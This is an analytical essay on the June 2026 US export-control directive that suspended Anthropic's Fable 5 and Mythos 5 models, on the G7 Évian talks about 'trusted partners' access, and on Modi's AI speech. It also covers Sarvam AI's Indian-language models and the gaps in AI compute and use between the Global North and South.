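By June Anthropic had two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was on general sale with safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and was available only to a much smaller group.

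On Friday 12 June, three days before the summit opened, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could not give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence from his department. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, says he threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. An unnamed US official said the models had to stay restricted until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, according to the conservative news site RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026). Anthropic objected that the concern did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the government should block models only through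 a transparent process set out in law.

The letter was an export control, a government rule that restricts which foreign countries or people may receive a technology. Greenberg Traurig describes it as the first known American use of such powers against a particular frontier model. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two provisions. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is an export regulation that Bloomberg describes as covering civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. The order applied well beyond adversaries, requiring a licence for a hospital in Toronto as well as a ministry in Beijing.

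American export law can also apply to sharing controlled technology with foreigners inside the United States. If a company in California shows a controlled design to an Indian engineer there, the law can treat this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. The letter covered deemed exports as well as ordinary ones, so it applied to foreign students and employees in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff.

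The deemed-export rule is easier to apply to a blueprint than to an AI model, because Anthropic's customers send requests over the internet and receive answers while the model stays on a server. Export control experts cited by the Miami Herald said the regulations do not control this kind of remote access. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog considers whether the government could have treated each answer as the export instead, but notes that the letter targeted the models, not their output. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is more favourable to the government, finding its legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

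In January the US House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access through the internet or cloud services, according to TechRepublic's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* (2026). The bill had not become law. Its supporters would hardly have needed it if the existing rules clearly covered such access, which makes the sceptics' reading of the law somewhat more likely. This did not help foreign users in June, because Anthropic complied the same evening.

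It did so by switching both models off for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that this was necessary to ensure compliance. The order restricted access by nationality, which is much harder to establish than location. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have stopped a French engineer in Texas. Many users also never log in to Anthropic, because they reach its models through their employers' internal tools and automated systems. Greenberg Traurig warned that a foreign employee's indirect use of such a tool could also count as a deemed export. To keep American customers online, Anthropic would have needed reliable information about the staff of every business it served, and the letter gave it no time to collect any.

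Anthropic's other models stayed available. The directive's wording did not cover Mythos Preview, the version offered to the Indian organisations ten days earlier. Most news reports referred only to "Mythos", so it is unclear whether the new partners could keep using Mythos Preview. The larger loss in India was probably Fable 5, which any business could buy until that Friday.

The Indian government quickly moved to reduce its dependence on foreign AI. It asked Niti Aayog, its policy think tank, to identify gaps in the country's AI strategy, and began planning infrastructure under domestic control, according to Free Press Journal's *Govt to double down on indigenous AI infra development*. Replacing Fable 5 this way would take years. TechRepublic notes that India's most advanced projects would still depend on foreign chips, and that India had few proven alternatives for frontier cybersecurity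 work or advanced programming. A US rule drafted under President Joe Biden would also have restricted India's access to those chips by leaving it outside the group of countries with the easiest access, but the Commerce Department withdrew the rule in May 2025, before it took effect.

### The talks on "trusted partners"

The directive unexpectedly changed India's position at the summit. Until 12 June, India had been asking for access that America's allies were likely to get first. Now Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan had lost access on the same terms, and their leaders were about to spend three days with Donald Trump.

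They raised it at the opening dinner on Monday 15 June, mainly with Lutnick. Three diplomatic sources told Reuters that the talks concerned a plan to let selected "trusted partners" use advanced models from Anthropic and other American firms (Arab News, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models, sources say*, 2026). One source said the partners might be countries or companies.

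That choice mattered a lot to India. Approval by country would, for the reasons Chaudhuri gave, favour allies that already had procedures for controlled technology. Approval by company would resemble Project Glasswing, for which a few Indian organisations had already qualified, but would leave out any bank or agency that nobody had nominated. Either way, the US government would decide who was trustworthy, whereas in April the decision had formally been Anthropic's. India was also badly placed to influence the design. The dinner took place the day before the sessions for partner countries began, and Reuters described the benefits as stronger defences for G7 countries against rivals such as China.

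The US government made few public commitments. A White House official said only that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies" and would keep addressing its security concerns about Anthropic's model. Relations with the company were bad. Trump had called it "radical left" and "woke" on social media, and European leaders planned to stay out of that quarrel and argue for cooperation, according to The National.

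Macron said on 17 June that it was a "good thing" that US officials recognised how dangerous frontier models could be, but he called their response "strictly nationalist", as Newsday (2026) reports. He strongly urged Washington not to keep the best models to itself, and warned that American AI companies could lose value if their customers could suddenly lose access. He proposed that the security agencies of democratic countries cooperate first, government to government, since all of them wanted to keep such models from authoritarian states. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

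The European Union wanted Washington to count Europe as a trusted partner. It had been seeking access to Mythos since before the directive, to study the model's implications for security, and its cybersecurity agency was among the organisations added to Project Glasswing in June. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the leaders and company executives that sharing was in the "mutual interest" of both sides, because their financial systems were connected and each used the other's technology. The point about finance is strong, since an attack on a European bank could also do damage in New York, but it applies less to India, whose banks have fewer such ties.

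German chancellor Friedrich Merz went further and said the new technologies should be available to all countries. This is hard to reconcile with a scheme for trusted partners, which is useful to Washington only if it leaves some countries out. Diplomats quoted by The National defended the scheme as a way for the United States and Europe to exchange innovations without helping China catch up. They described the talks as "delicate and evolving", and there was no agreement when the leaders and their guests met for lunch on 17 June, where Modi made his own case for access.

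## What Modi said at Évian on 17 June 2026

Modi spoke at the leaders' working lunch on AI, in a session called "Ensuring a Safe, Rapid and Efficient Rollout of AI". His text was less than 600 words in English. About a sixth of it was on children and an eighth on access to frontier models. He listed four suggestions near the end.

### The speech and the reports of it

The Indian government published the speech in Hindi and in an English translation, which PMIndia and the Embassy of India, Kathmandu both carry. It also issued a press summary, which much of the news coverage relied on. According to the summary (PMIndia, 2026), Modi said that AI "must be anchored in the principles of inclusivity, security, and public good". Neither the English translation nor the Hindi original on narendramodi.in contains this phrase.

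Modi may have added the phrase while speaking, but IANS's *PM Modi urges global AI standards, child safety at G7 Summit* (2026), a same-day report, follows the published text closely and doesn't have it either. More likely, whoever wrote the summary took the words from Modi's passage on cybersecurity, where he spoke of "inclusive" access, secure countries and a "Global Public Good", and attached them to the MANAV vision, India's list of AI principles. IANS's *G7 Summit* (2026) put the phrase in its headline and attributed it to the foreign ministry. Digital Watch's *Prime Minister Modi promotes human-centred AI governance at G7* attributed it directly to Modi.

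The summary also changes Modi's proposal for regulatory sandboxes to "regulatory guidelines". Unlike a sandbox, guidelines usually apply to a whole industry and don't relax any rules. ThePrint's *‘AI must empower people, protect human dignity’* (2026), a news agency report based on the summary, repeats the change. It also doesn't mention children or the Pope, because the summary leaves out both.

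The Hindi and English texts mostly match, but a few of the differences affect what Modi asked for.

| Subject | Hindi original | English translation | Press summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to frontier models | For "all democratic countries" | For "democratic nations" | For "democratic countries" |
| Aviation and shipping | Global rules benefited the whole world | The same, with lessons for developing and deploying AI | Not included |
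| Tools against deepfakes | Technologies such as watermarks | Watermarking and content authentication | None named |
| Benefits for the Global South | "Our effort should be" that they arrive | "We must ensure" that they arrive | They "must reach" these countries |

### Ordinary people and the Pope's letter

Modi began by thanking Macron and listing areas where AI was already useful, such as research, government and healthcare. He then said that the true measure of AI was how much it empowers ordinary people, not how powerful the machines become. He did not suggest how to measure empowerment, and whom a system empowers could depend on who uses it. For example, the same software could help farmers claim subsidies or help the subsidy office reject claims faster, which would mostly empower the office.

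In support of this view, Modi cited the Pope, who he said had recently named "human values, inclusivity, and meaningful human control" as the foundation for AI. Modi's Hindi word for the Pope's text was *patra*, or letter, which suggests he meant the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, since an encyclical is a letter in which a pope sets out Church teaching. The English translation calls the text a "message", which could lead readers to confuse it with *Preserving Human Voices and Faces* (Leo XIV, 2026), a shorter, earlier text issued in January as the Pope's message for the Church's World Day of Social Communications.

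Leo XIV signed the encyclical on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on workers in industrial economies. The Vatican released the new encyclical ten days later. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives its subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence".

*The Pope, Modi and AI* (Dayal, 2026) summarises the encyclical as starting from human dignity, which people have by existing, whatever their abilities, wealth or choices. Leo fears that people will come to see themselves and one another as products of "algorithmic assessment". He argues that AI is not morally neutral, because its design matters as well as its use. He objects to a few private companies controlling it, and to employers who systematically sacrifice jobs for higher profits. He wants to "disarm AI"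 by removing it from military and economic interests. *Magnifica Humanitas and MANAV* (Vajiram & Ravi, 2026) also reports his warning that claims of neutrality can hide discrimination.

Modi described the letter's general direction fairly. Both men put human beings at the centre, and both think design helps determine whether AI does harm. But Modi left out the demands that a government seeking AI investment would find hardest to accept. "Meaningful human control" is a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons, and Leo's call to disarm AI goes much further. That call is also in tension with Modi's request, later in the speech, for models to use in national cyber defence, although the two don't quite contradict each other because protecting a hospital's network need not be a military use.

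Dayal, an Indian journalist, had written on 1 June that India's response to the encyclical was lukewarm. This didn't surprise him, because he thought Leo was criticising people like India's leaders, who had given technology companies land, water, power and tax concessions while keeping the AI guidelines voluntary. Dayal cites no official response, so it is hard to check whether it was lukewarm, but he is right that the guidelines are voluntary.

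Vajiram & Ravi took the opposite view on 5 June, listing seven areas in which Leo and Modi agree, so people were drawing the comparison before Modi did. The two agree only loosely in some of these areas, such as work, where Leo wants to protect jobs and Modi argues that technology mostly changes the nature of work and creates new jobs.

### Children

Modi called children's safety in the rollout of AI "extremely important". He said AI could teach children in their native languages, encourage their creativity and adapt lessons to each child, but without safeguards it could expose them to misinformation, deepfakes and exploitation. The outcome, he said, depended on values, design and governance. He said the digital space should be a place for children to learn, "not a tool for manipulation".

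None of Modi's four suggestions mentions children, although safe-by-design systems and common tests could both include protections for them. He also did not say what companies should do to protect children, or for which ages, but the G7 leaders' call on minors, which India supported, gives ministers a deadline for assessing progress.

### The argument for access

Modi made his case for access to frontier models in five sentences, without mentioning the United States, Anthropic or the directive of 12 June. He said the models were creating unprecedented opportunities in cybersecurity. He added that "no country can be truly secure in cyberspace unless all countries are secure", and that for that reason India had always viewed cyberspace as a "Global Public Good". He argued that access to the technology should so be "broad and inclusive", and concluded that democratic nations should have such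 models to protect their critical information infrastructure, the computer systems on which essential services depend.

In economics, a good is public if it is hard to exclude anyone from benefiting and one person's use does not leave less for others. A lighthouse is a common example, since it guides every passing ship, whether or not the shipowner has paid. Cyberspace as a whole doesn't fit this definition well, because telephone companies disconnect customers and governments sometimes shut down the internet.

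A frontier model fits even less well. Anthropic shut out every user of two models on the evening it received the directive, so exclusion is easy. Answering one user's question doesn't wear out the model, but it does use limited computing power. Economists use the term "club good" for something that is excludable but largely unaffected by extra users, such as a streaming service.

Modi may have been using the term loosely. In a post on X that day, quoted by IANS, he called for a cyberspace that "furthers the global public good". Someone can have that aim without believing that cyberspace is a public good in the economic sense.

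The argument works better if the public good is the security the models help produce. Anyone can install a published fix for Linux, for example, without leaving less for others. Insecurity also crosses borders. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread through a Ukrainian accounting program and severely damaged companies elsewhere, including the Danish shipping firm Maersk.

If Modi's premise is literally true, cybersecurity is what economists call a weakest-link good, meaning that everybody gets only as much protection as the smallest individual contribution provides. The usual example is a sea wall around a low island, with each landowner building one stretch. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so the other owners gain most by helping whoever has built least, even if they dislike him. By the same reasoning, the countries with the weakest defences should get the models first, and many of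 those are not democracies, so Modi's premise supports much wider access than he asked for.

The premise is also too strong, since a country with good defences suffers less from an attack even if its neighbours are careless. In the Hindi text, Modi said that no country can be "completely" secure until all are. That is probably true, but it doesn't help much in deciding who should have the models, because having them wouldn't make any country completely secure either.

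There is still a good case for giving access only to democracies. A model that finds software flaws for repair can also find them for attack, so each new government with access is a potential attacker as well as a defender. Elections, courts and a free press offer some protection against a government that misuses the model, and other countries would still benefit from the published fixes. "Broad and inclusive" could then mean as broad as is safe. However, the fixes would seldom cover software used only in countries without access.

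Democracy is a poor proxy for responsible use. Democratic governments also run offensive cyber operations, and some spy on their citizens. Dayal points to Pegasus, Israeli spyware that infected the phones of Indian journalists. A well-meaning democracy with poor security might also let thieves access the model. An organisation's security practices and a log of its queries would be better evidence of the risk, and Anthropic already set security requirements for Glasswing's new members.

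There is also no agreed list of democracies, and Modi did not say what counts as one. In 2021 the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that rates political systems, reclassified India as an "electoral autocracy", a description the Indian government rejects. Washington could in principle use Modi's criterion to exclude India. Egypt, another guest at Évian, would be even less likely to meet it.

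The word "democratic" nevertheless had a diplomatic advantage for India. According to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*, France argued that denying the models to allies was itself dangerous, because governments needed stronger tools to protect energy, water, communications and health networks. India could not rely on that argument because it has no such alliance with Washington. Calling for access for democracies gave India the same claim as France and still excluded China, as any scheme acceptable to Washington would have to.

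The following day Modi made a more universal case at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. He said technology leads to progress only when it is "democratised" (Jacob, 2026, *Technology can lead to progress only when it is democratized*). He apparently meant spreading it to everybody, which fits "broad and inclusive" better than a list of approved countries would.

### The four proposals

Modi presented his suggestions as a way to balance safety, speed and efficiency. He first suggested that governments promote safe-by-design AI systems, with safety as "a fundamental element of AI design from the very beginning". It can be hard to tell whether a safeguard is part of the design. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, differs from Mythos 5 in its safeguards against misuse. A critic could call these an additional feature of the kind Modi warned about, while Anthropic could reply that it planned them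 before release.

He then called for "common standards, testing frameworks, and regulatory sandboxes" for the deployment of AI, so that rules could keep pace with innovation. He cited civil aviation and maritime transport as models, where he said common global rules had benefited all countries. In the English text, he adds that similar lessons apply to the development of AI as well as its deployment, but the Hindi text has no such sentence. The difference matters because standards for deployment might specify how a hospital tests a diagnostic tool before using it, while standards for development could also govern how a company trains a model and protects it from theft.

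The transport examples do not fit easily with the request for access. Aviation and shipping rules are useful largely because countries of all political kinds take part, including China. Bitter argues that the G7's emerging AI framework excludes China altogether, which leaves its claim to universal legitimacy in doubt. Modi could answer that sharing rules with a rival is much safer than sharing a model. This seems right, since a common test for medical chatbots would not give anyone a new way to attack a power grid.

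Modi's third suggestion was stronger global cooperation against deepfakes, misinformation and cyber fraud. He wanted governments to encourage tools such as digital watermarks and content authentication, which help people identify AI-made content. These tools mainly help against deepfakes, and would do little about false rumours or fraudulent phone calls that come from real people.

Finally, he said that the benefits of AI must reach all countries of the Global South, and that AI should not widen existing divides. Here he made no exception for non-democracies. The two positions are compatible if "benefits" means useful products rather than frontier models, since a clinic in Cairo could use an AI tool to read X-rays even if the Egyptian government had no access to Mythos. Modi did not specify which benefits he meant. The Hindi wording is weaker, committing governments only to make an effort.

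He closed by saying that AI should expand people's potential, protect their dignity and help them "make informed choices". In the original, he said this sentence in English and used the phrase "empower human choice". He added that India would continue to work with all partners.

### What Modi left out

Modi proposed no binding duty for any government or company, and no penalty for ignoring the common standards. He did not name an institution to write them, although his own examples, aviation and shipping, depend on such institutions. Governments negotiate the rules for aircraft at the International Civil Aviation Organization and the rules for ships at the International Maritime Organization, both UN agencies. Modi did not offer money for the Global South or ask other countries for any.

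He also set no timetable, although he had asked for one in 2023. His short lunch speech left little room for detail, but he could have named a date or an institution in a few words.

At Évian, Modi named familiar dangers, including deepfakes, the exploitation of children and cyberattacks. He did not directly address the possibility that people could lose control of AI systems, although he had retold the paperclip problem in February. He came closest when he attributed a concern for "meaningful human control" to the Pope and said that human beings must remain at the centre of technology.

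Modi also did not mention the solution to unequal access he had proposed in February, which was open code that everybody could share. He gave no reason, but the dispute over Mythos suggests a possible one. If a developer openly released a model that could find thousands of serious software flaws, attackers could download it as easily as defenders.

### Reactions

Most coverage relayed the speech or the press summary without assessing the argument. Bitter's analysis of the lunch, published a month later, does not discuss Modi's speech, but it reports that Macron expected progress within weeks on broadening access to the leading American models. This is weak evidence that Modi had any influence, because Macron and other European leaders had been pressing for this before Modi spoke.

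Modi also met Trump on the margins of the summit. According to the Indian account in ThePrint, they welcomed progress on defence, energy, trade and "strategic technologies". The account does not mention AI models. They told their officials to work towards an interim trade agreement as soon as possible, and the US trade representative was due in India the following week. The negotiations may help explain why Modi did not name the United States when he asked for access.

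In India, *The fable lesson* (Yadav, 2026), published six days after the speech, bases its case for access on bargaining power rather than a public good. Yadav describes India as the largest market for AI users and developers after the United States and China, and cites a finding that 41% of Indian workers use AI almost every day, compared with 26% in China and 19% in the United States. Yadav argues that India should use its market as leverage instead of rushing to build its own frontier model, for which it lacks the computing power and chip industry. Like Chaudhuri's point about American investment in India, this argument is more likely to persuade AI companies than the US government.

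## Sarvam AI at the leaders' lunch and AI for the Global South

Executives from twelve technology companies were sitting with the leaders at Évian when Modi asked that the benefits of AI reach the whole Global South. Sarvam AI, represented by its co-founder Pratyush Kumar, was the only one of these companies from a developing country. The three-year-old Bengaluru firm trains models on Indian languages.

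### The guests and where they sat

The working lunch began at 1:55 pm on 17 June and lasted about 110 minutes, according to *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026), published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its list of companies misspells Sarvam as "Salvum". Five of the companies were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Salesforce and Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to Google. The other six G7 members had one company each: Mistral AI (France), Cohere (Canada), Black Forest Labs (Germany), Domyn (Italy), Sakana AI (Japan) and Synthesia (Britain). The leaders of Brazil, Egypt, Kenya and South Korea attended, but no companies from those countries did.

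Technical rank alone does not explain this list. Synthesia makes video presenters and Salesforce sells business software, while the strong Chinese developers were absent. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* attributes the range of companies to France's wish to present AI as a global subject rather than an American one. Bitter sees it as a message to Washington that the other G7 members do not want to depend on American technology. Both explanations could be right, and India's inclusion fits either.

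The press could not attend, but photographs show Trump sitting between OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, and Macron between Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Salesforce's Marc Benioff. Axios' *New global order* concludes that the companies "are now the equivalent of nation-states". The Policy Center for the New South uses a milder term, "quasi-diplomatic players". In *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, Kirton (2026) counts only one earlier formal session between leaders and companies at a G7 summit, with internet executives at Deauville in 2011.

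But a good seat at the lunch did not necessarily bring power. Amodei sat beside Macron while two of Anthropic's models were still offline because of Lutnick's letter, and Lutnick had come to the lunch with Trump. The Next Web reports that the meeting produced no binding commitments, but the executives did gain access. Altman met separately with many of the leaders. Axios describes Altman, Amodei and Meta's Alexandr Wang posing with Macron in the chair usually kept for a visiting president, but mentions no such photograph of Kumar.

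### One meeting under several names

The official records describe one meeting in terms that could suggest two. PMIndia reports that Modi addressed an "Outreach Session" on the "rollout" of AI, while the Japanese ministry reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, attended a "working lunch" on AI "adoption". Other accounts use "deployment", and "effective" instead of "efficient". These are probably separate translations of one French title, since *efficace* can mean either "effective" or "efficient".

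The working session Modi addressed and the leaders' lunch on AI were almost certainly the same meeting. News On AIR's *PM Modi participates in G7 working session* (2026) places Modi at the working lunch with the G7 members, the partner countries and the company heads. Asia Business Daily's *Trump* (2026) describes the lunch as the summit's final session and reports that all five invited leaders attended. A Reuters caption in Malay Mail's *South Korea’s Lee leaves G7 with Trump’s pen after talks* (2026) also places the partners at the lunch. The Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *G7 Evian Summit* (2026) lists a session on growth and the lunch on AI in Takaichi's programme for the day, but no other AI session that Modi could have addressed. Some confusion may come from reports such as IANS's *India AI firm joins G7 tech talks in France* (2026), which names the G7 and EU leaders at the lunch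 but leaves out Modi.

Modi and Kumar were in the same room, but nothing Kumar said there is on record, and he may not have spoken at all. Reporters obtained remarks by Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Cohere's Aidan Gomez, mostly about standards and cooperation among democracies. Amodei also asked for structured access to frontier models, which was close to Modi's own request. NDTV's *India A Hard Benchmark For What AI Needs To Get Right* covers a February conference where Kumar argued that India's diversity makes it a hard test for AI and that the country "should be building it".

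### The company and its models

Kumar and Vivek Raghavan founded Sarvam in 2023. Raghavan had worked on the Aadhaar identity system, and Kumar had helped start a research group on Indian languages at IIT Madras. The company had raised $54 million by March 2026, according to Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment* (2026). On 15 June, the day the summit opened, Sarvam announced another $234 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion. The IT services company HCLTech invested $150 million of this and will develop models with Sarvam for HCLTech's global clients, as CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026) reports.

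The money was to pay for models that can write code, work on cybersecurity and carry out tasks as agents, according to Prokerala's *Sarvam AI turns unicorn after raising $234 million in Series B round* (2026). The other investors included two American venture firms, Bessemer and Khosla, so the company that India presents as its sovereign AI developer has American shareholders. Das (2026) reports in *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports* that by late October Sarvam had raised $345 million of the $399 million that went to Indian-language AI start-ups in 2026.

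The Indian government helped through the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. Among other things, the mission makes scarce AI chips cheaper for Indian developers. About 20 start-ups rented chips at a 40% discount, Kumar said in November, and Sarvam used them to train its largest model. According to Kanchwala in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*, Kumar stressed that the state paid the subsidy to cloud providers and gave Sarvam no money directly. Although the support was indirect, a 40% discount on what was probably one of the company's largest costs is substantial.

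Sarvam announced two models at the New Delhi summit in February. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which are made of many small parts and use only a few of them for each piece of text. This makes a large model cheaper to run. The table gives their size in parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training. The last column is an overall score from *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

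| Model | Total parameters | Parameters in use at a time | How Sarvam made it | Score, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam M | 23.6 billion | All | Adapted from a Mistral model | 8 |
| Sarvam 30B | 32 billion | 2.4 billion | From scratch | 12 |
| Sarvam 105B | 106 billion | About 10 billion | From scratch | 18 |

The two newer models have an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone download, change and sell them. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B* lists the supported languages as English and the ten most-spoken Indian languages. Users can write the Indian languages in their native scripts, in Latin letters or mixed with English, as many Indians do in text messages.

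Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes the results generously, saying that the larger model matches or beats most models of its class. But in the company's own table, gpt-oss-120B, a free OpenAI model of similar size, does better on eight of the 14 tests. Artificial Analysis found a wider gap, scoring the OpenAI model at 33 and Sarvam's at 18. Sarvam 105B completed 1.5% of a set of hard programming tasks, compared with 20.5% for a Chinese model of about the same size. It also tended to guess when it did not know an answer. It was relatively strong on some agentic tasks, where it slightly outperformed the Chinese model.

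Sarvam claims a clear lead in Indian languages. The company translated 110 English prompts into 22 Indian languages, each in two scripts, and had Google's Gemini 3 pick the better of two answers. Sarvam 105B won 90% of these comparisons on average. A strong result is unsurprising for a model trained so heavily on Indian languages, but Sarvam designed the test itself, and the prompts were translated from English rather than taken from questions Indian users had asked. The result also depends partly on two American models, because Gemini checked usefulness against reference answers by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

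Sarvam's models are not near the frontier. The company reports that its larger model scored 45% on a test of repairing real software, compared with 66.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. By late 2026 the strongest public models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, several generations later. Sarvam doesn't claim to compete with them. It released an improved version of the 105B model on 22 November and placed it in the "Flash-Lite" class, named after Google's cheap, lightweight models. Kanchwala cites figures from a user on X in which the new version averages 73.9 on eight tests of conversational agents, level with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at 74.0 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at 66.3.

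Models in this class are useful because most people who ask a chatbot about a crop loan do not need one that can find flaws in an operating system. Sarvam charges 10 rupees per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and 25 rupees per million output tokens, both introductory prices until the end of 2026. The same user on X puts the price at about $0.15, a fifth or less of Google's. That can't be the output price alone, since 25 rupees would equal $0.15 only if a dollar were worth 167 rupees. It is probably an average weighted towards the cheaper input tokens, so the saving may be real, but it will depend on how much text a customer sends and receives.

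### Why Indian languages cost more

Before a language model processes a sentence, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens. A token may be a whole word, a single letter or part of a letter. Developers choose the tokens by finding the strings that occur most often in a large sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, most of the tokens are English words, and the tokens for other scripts are mainly fragments.

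A typical tokeniser splits the question "Where is the school?" into five tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark, because these common words are all on its list. The Hindi version, स्कूल कहाँ है?, has only three words, but a computer stores them as eleven separate letters and signs because Hindi writes most vowels as marks attached to consonants. If the tokeniser has those letters and signs on its list but no Hindi words, it produces 14 tokens, including the two spaces and the question mark. The Tamil version, பள்ளி எங்கே இருக்கிறது?, has 20 letters and signs, which make 23 tokens in the same way.

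AI companies usually charge by the token. If a bank pays $1,000 for a month of answers in English, the same answers at these ratios would cost $2,800 in Hindi and $4,600 in Tamil. They would also arrive more slowly, since a model writes one token at a time, and a long document would reach the model's length limit sooner. But a tokeniser with all three Hindi words on its list would need only four tokens, one fewer than in English. The extra cost comes from the sample of text used to build the list, which developers can change.

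When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, it published the number of tokens its old and new tokenisers each used for the same greeting in many languages.

| Language | Tokens, old | Tokens, new | Cost relative to English, old | Cost relative to English, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 24 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Tamil | 116 | 35 | 4.3 | 1.5 |

So the cost of tokens is no longer a strong reason for India to have its own models, at least for Hindi, but it is a better reason for smaller languages. Sarvam reports that its tokeniser needs fewer tokens per word than other open tokenisers, with the largest advantage in languages such as Odia, Santali and Manipuri. Of these three, only Odia has enough speakers to be among the ten languages that the 105B model officially supports.

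The shortage of text is harder to fix. In Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, more than 40% of the pages are in English and roughly 0.2% are in Hindi, which has over 500 million speakers. A model trained on little Hindi makes more mistakes when writing it and contains less information about what people discuss in it. To compensate, Sarvam devoted a large part of its training to Indian languages and generated additional text artificially. This improves fluency, but generated text can't contain local facts that nobody has put online.

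### The gap that Modi wanted to close

In his fourth proposal, Modi said that AI should not widen "existing divides". The widest is in computing power. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China 15%. University of Oxford researchers found the same year that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. India does better than most developing countries, but the 38,000 chips that Modi cited in February are few compared with the 200,000 or so that Elon Musk's company xAI had in a single Memphis data centre in 2025.

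The gap in use is smaller. Microsoft estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, against 14.1% in the Global South. That gap had grown by almost a percentage point in six months. The estimate starts from data on Microsoft's own products, so it may be less reliable in countries where most people go online by phone.

South Korean president Lee Jae-myung had also raised the problem a day earlier, telling the leaders that many developing countries struggle to get advanced AI, according to TRT World's *South Korea's Lee highlights AI inequality, pushes for global partnership at G7* (2026). At the lunch, Lee warned that gaps in AI capability must not become gaps in development, and described a Korean policy of giving every citizen some access to AI. Takaichi said Japan was working with countries of the Global South on AI suited to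 local conditions.

The G7 leaders had also promised help to developing countries in their 2025 statement, which listed several programmes, including AI for Development and the AI Hub for Sustainable Development. Some of its wording was cautious, such as the offer of access to AI "on mutually agreed terms". At Évian, all ten commitments that the G7 Research Group filed under digital subjects concerned minors, and the passages on frontier models that Bitter quotes from the leaders' texts were about cybersecurity, not development.

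India mainly offers other countries its experience. In a foreword to a summit report (GPAI, 2024), junior minister Jitin Prasada wrote that other nations want to copy India's digital public infrastructure, meaning shared state-backed systems such as Aadhaar and the UPI payment network. He expected India's AI tools to have "the same future". The comparison is only partly convincing, because a payment system works much the same way in any language, while a model trained on Marathi is of little use in Swahili.

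Some of Sarvam's work could still help abroad, since Bengali is the main language of Bangladesh and millions of people in Sri Lanka speak Tamil. For other countries, Sarvam's method may be more useful than its model. The company published instructions for training and running the November version along with the model itself. A compressed copy runs on a single graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory, so a hospital or a small ministry could operate it without a data centre.

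At the session on growth that day, Modi proposed a way to share the costs of connectivity projects linking Africa, Latin America and the Pacific islands. The partnership, called IMPACT, would combine "G7's capital, India's talent and Global South's ownership", according to News On AIR's summary. A similar plan for language data or computing power would have made the fourth proposal much more concrete.

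### National models or foreign ones

Governments that want AI in their own languages can fund a national model or buy access to foreign ones. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation in New Delhi, argued for buying. *Scaling the summit*, an article in IIT Madras's magazine Shaastra, reports that he called complete technological self-containment unrealistic and said real sovereignty meant owning and using the best technology available. The article contrasts his view with the fear in formerly colonised countries of "a new colonial trap" if AI is not trained on their languages and data.

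Kratsios is right about cost. Sarvam took nearly all the private money for Indian-language AI in 2026 and had subsidised chips, yet its model is still in the lightweight class. Kenya or Egypt would find even that difficult. A country with a national model would also still depend on foreign chips, which Business Today quotes a source as expecting India to import for perhaps five more years. Foreign developers are also improving their models in Indian languages without being asked. *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) describes a market already crowded with global companies, in which Sarvam is betting on local adaptation.

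The weakness in his argument is the word "owning". Anthropic's foreign customers could use the best technology but didn't own it, and on the evening of 12 June they lost access within hours of an order from his own government. A country that runs its tax office or clinics on such a model takes the same risk. A somewhat worse model that nobody abroad can switch off may be the better choice for these services.

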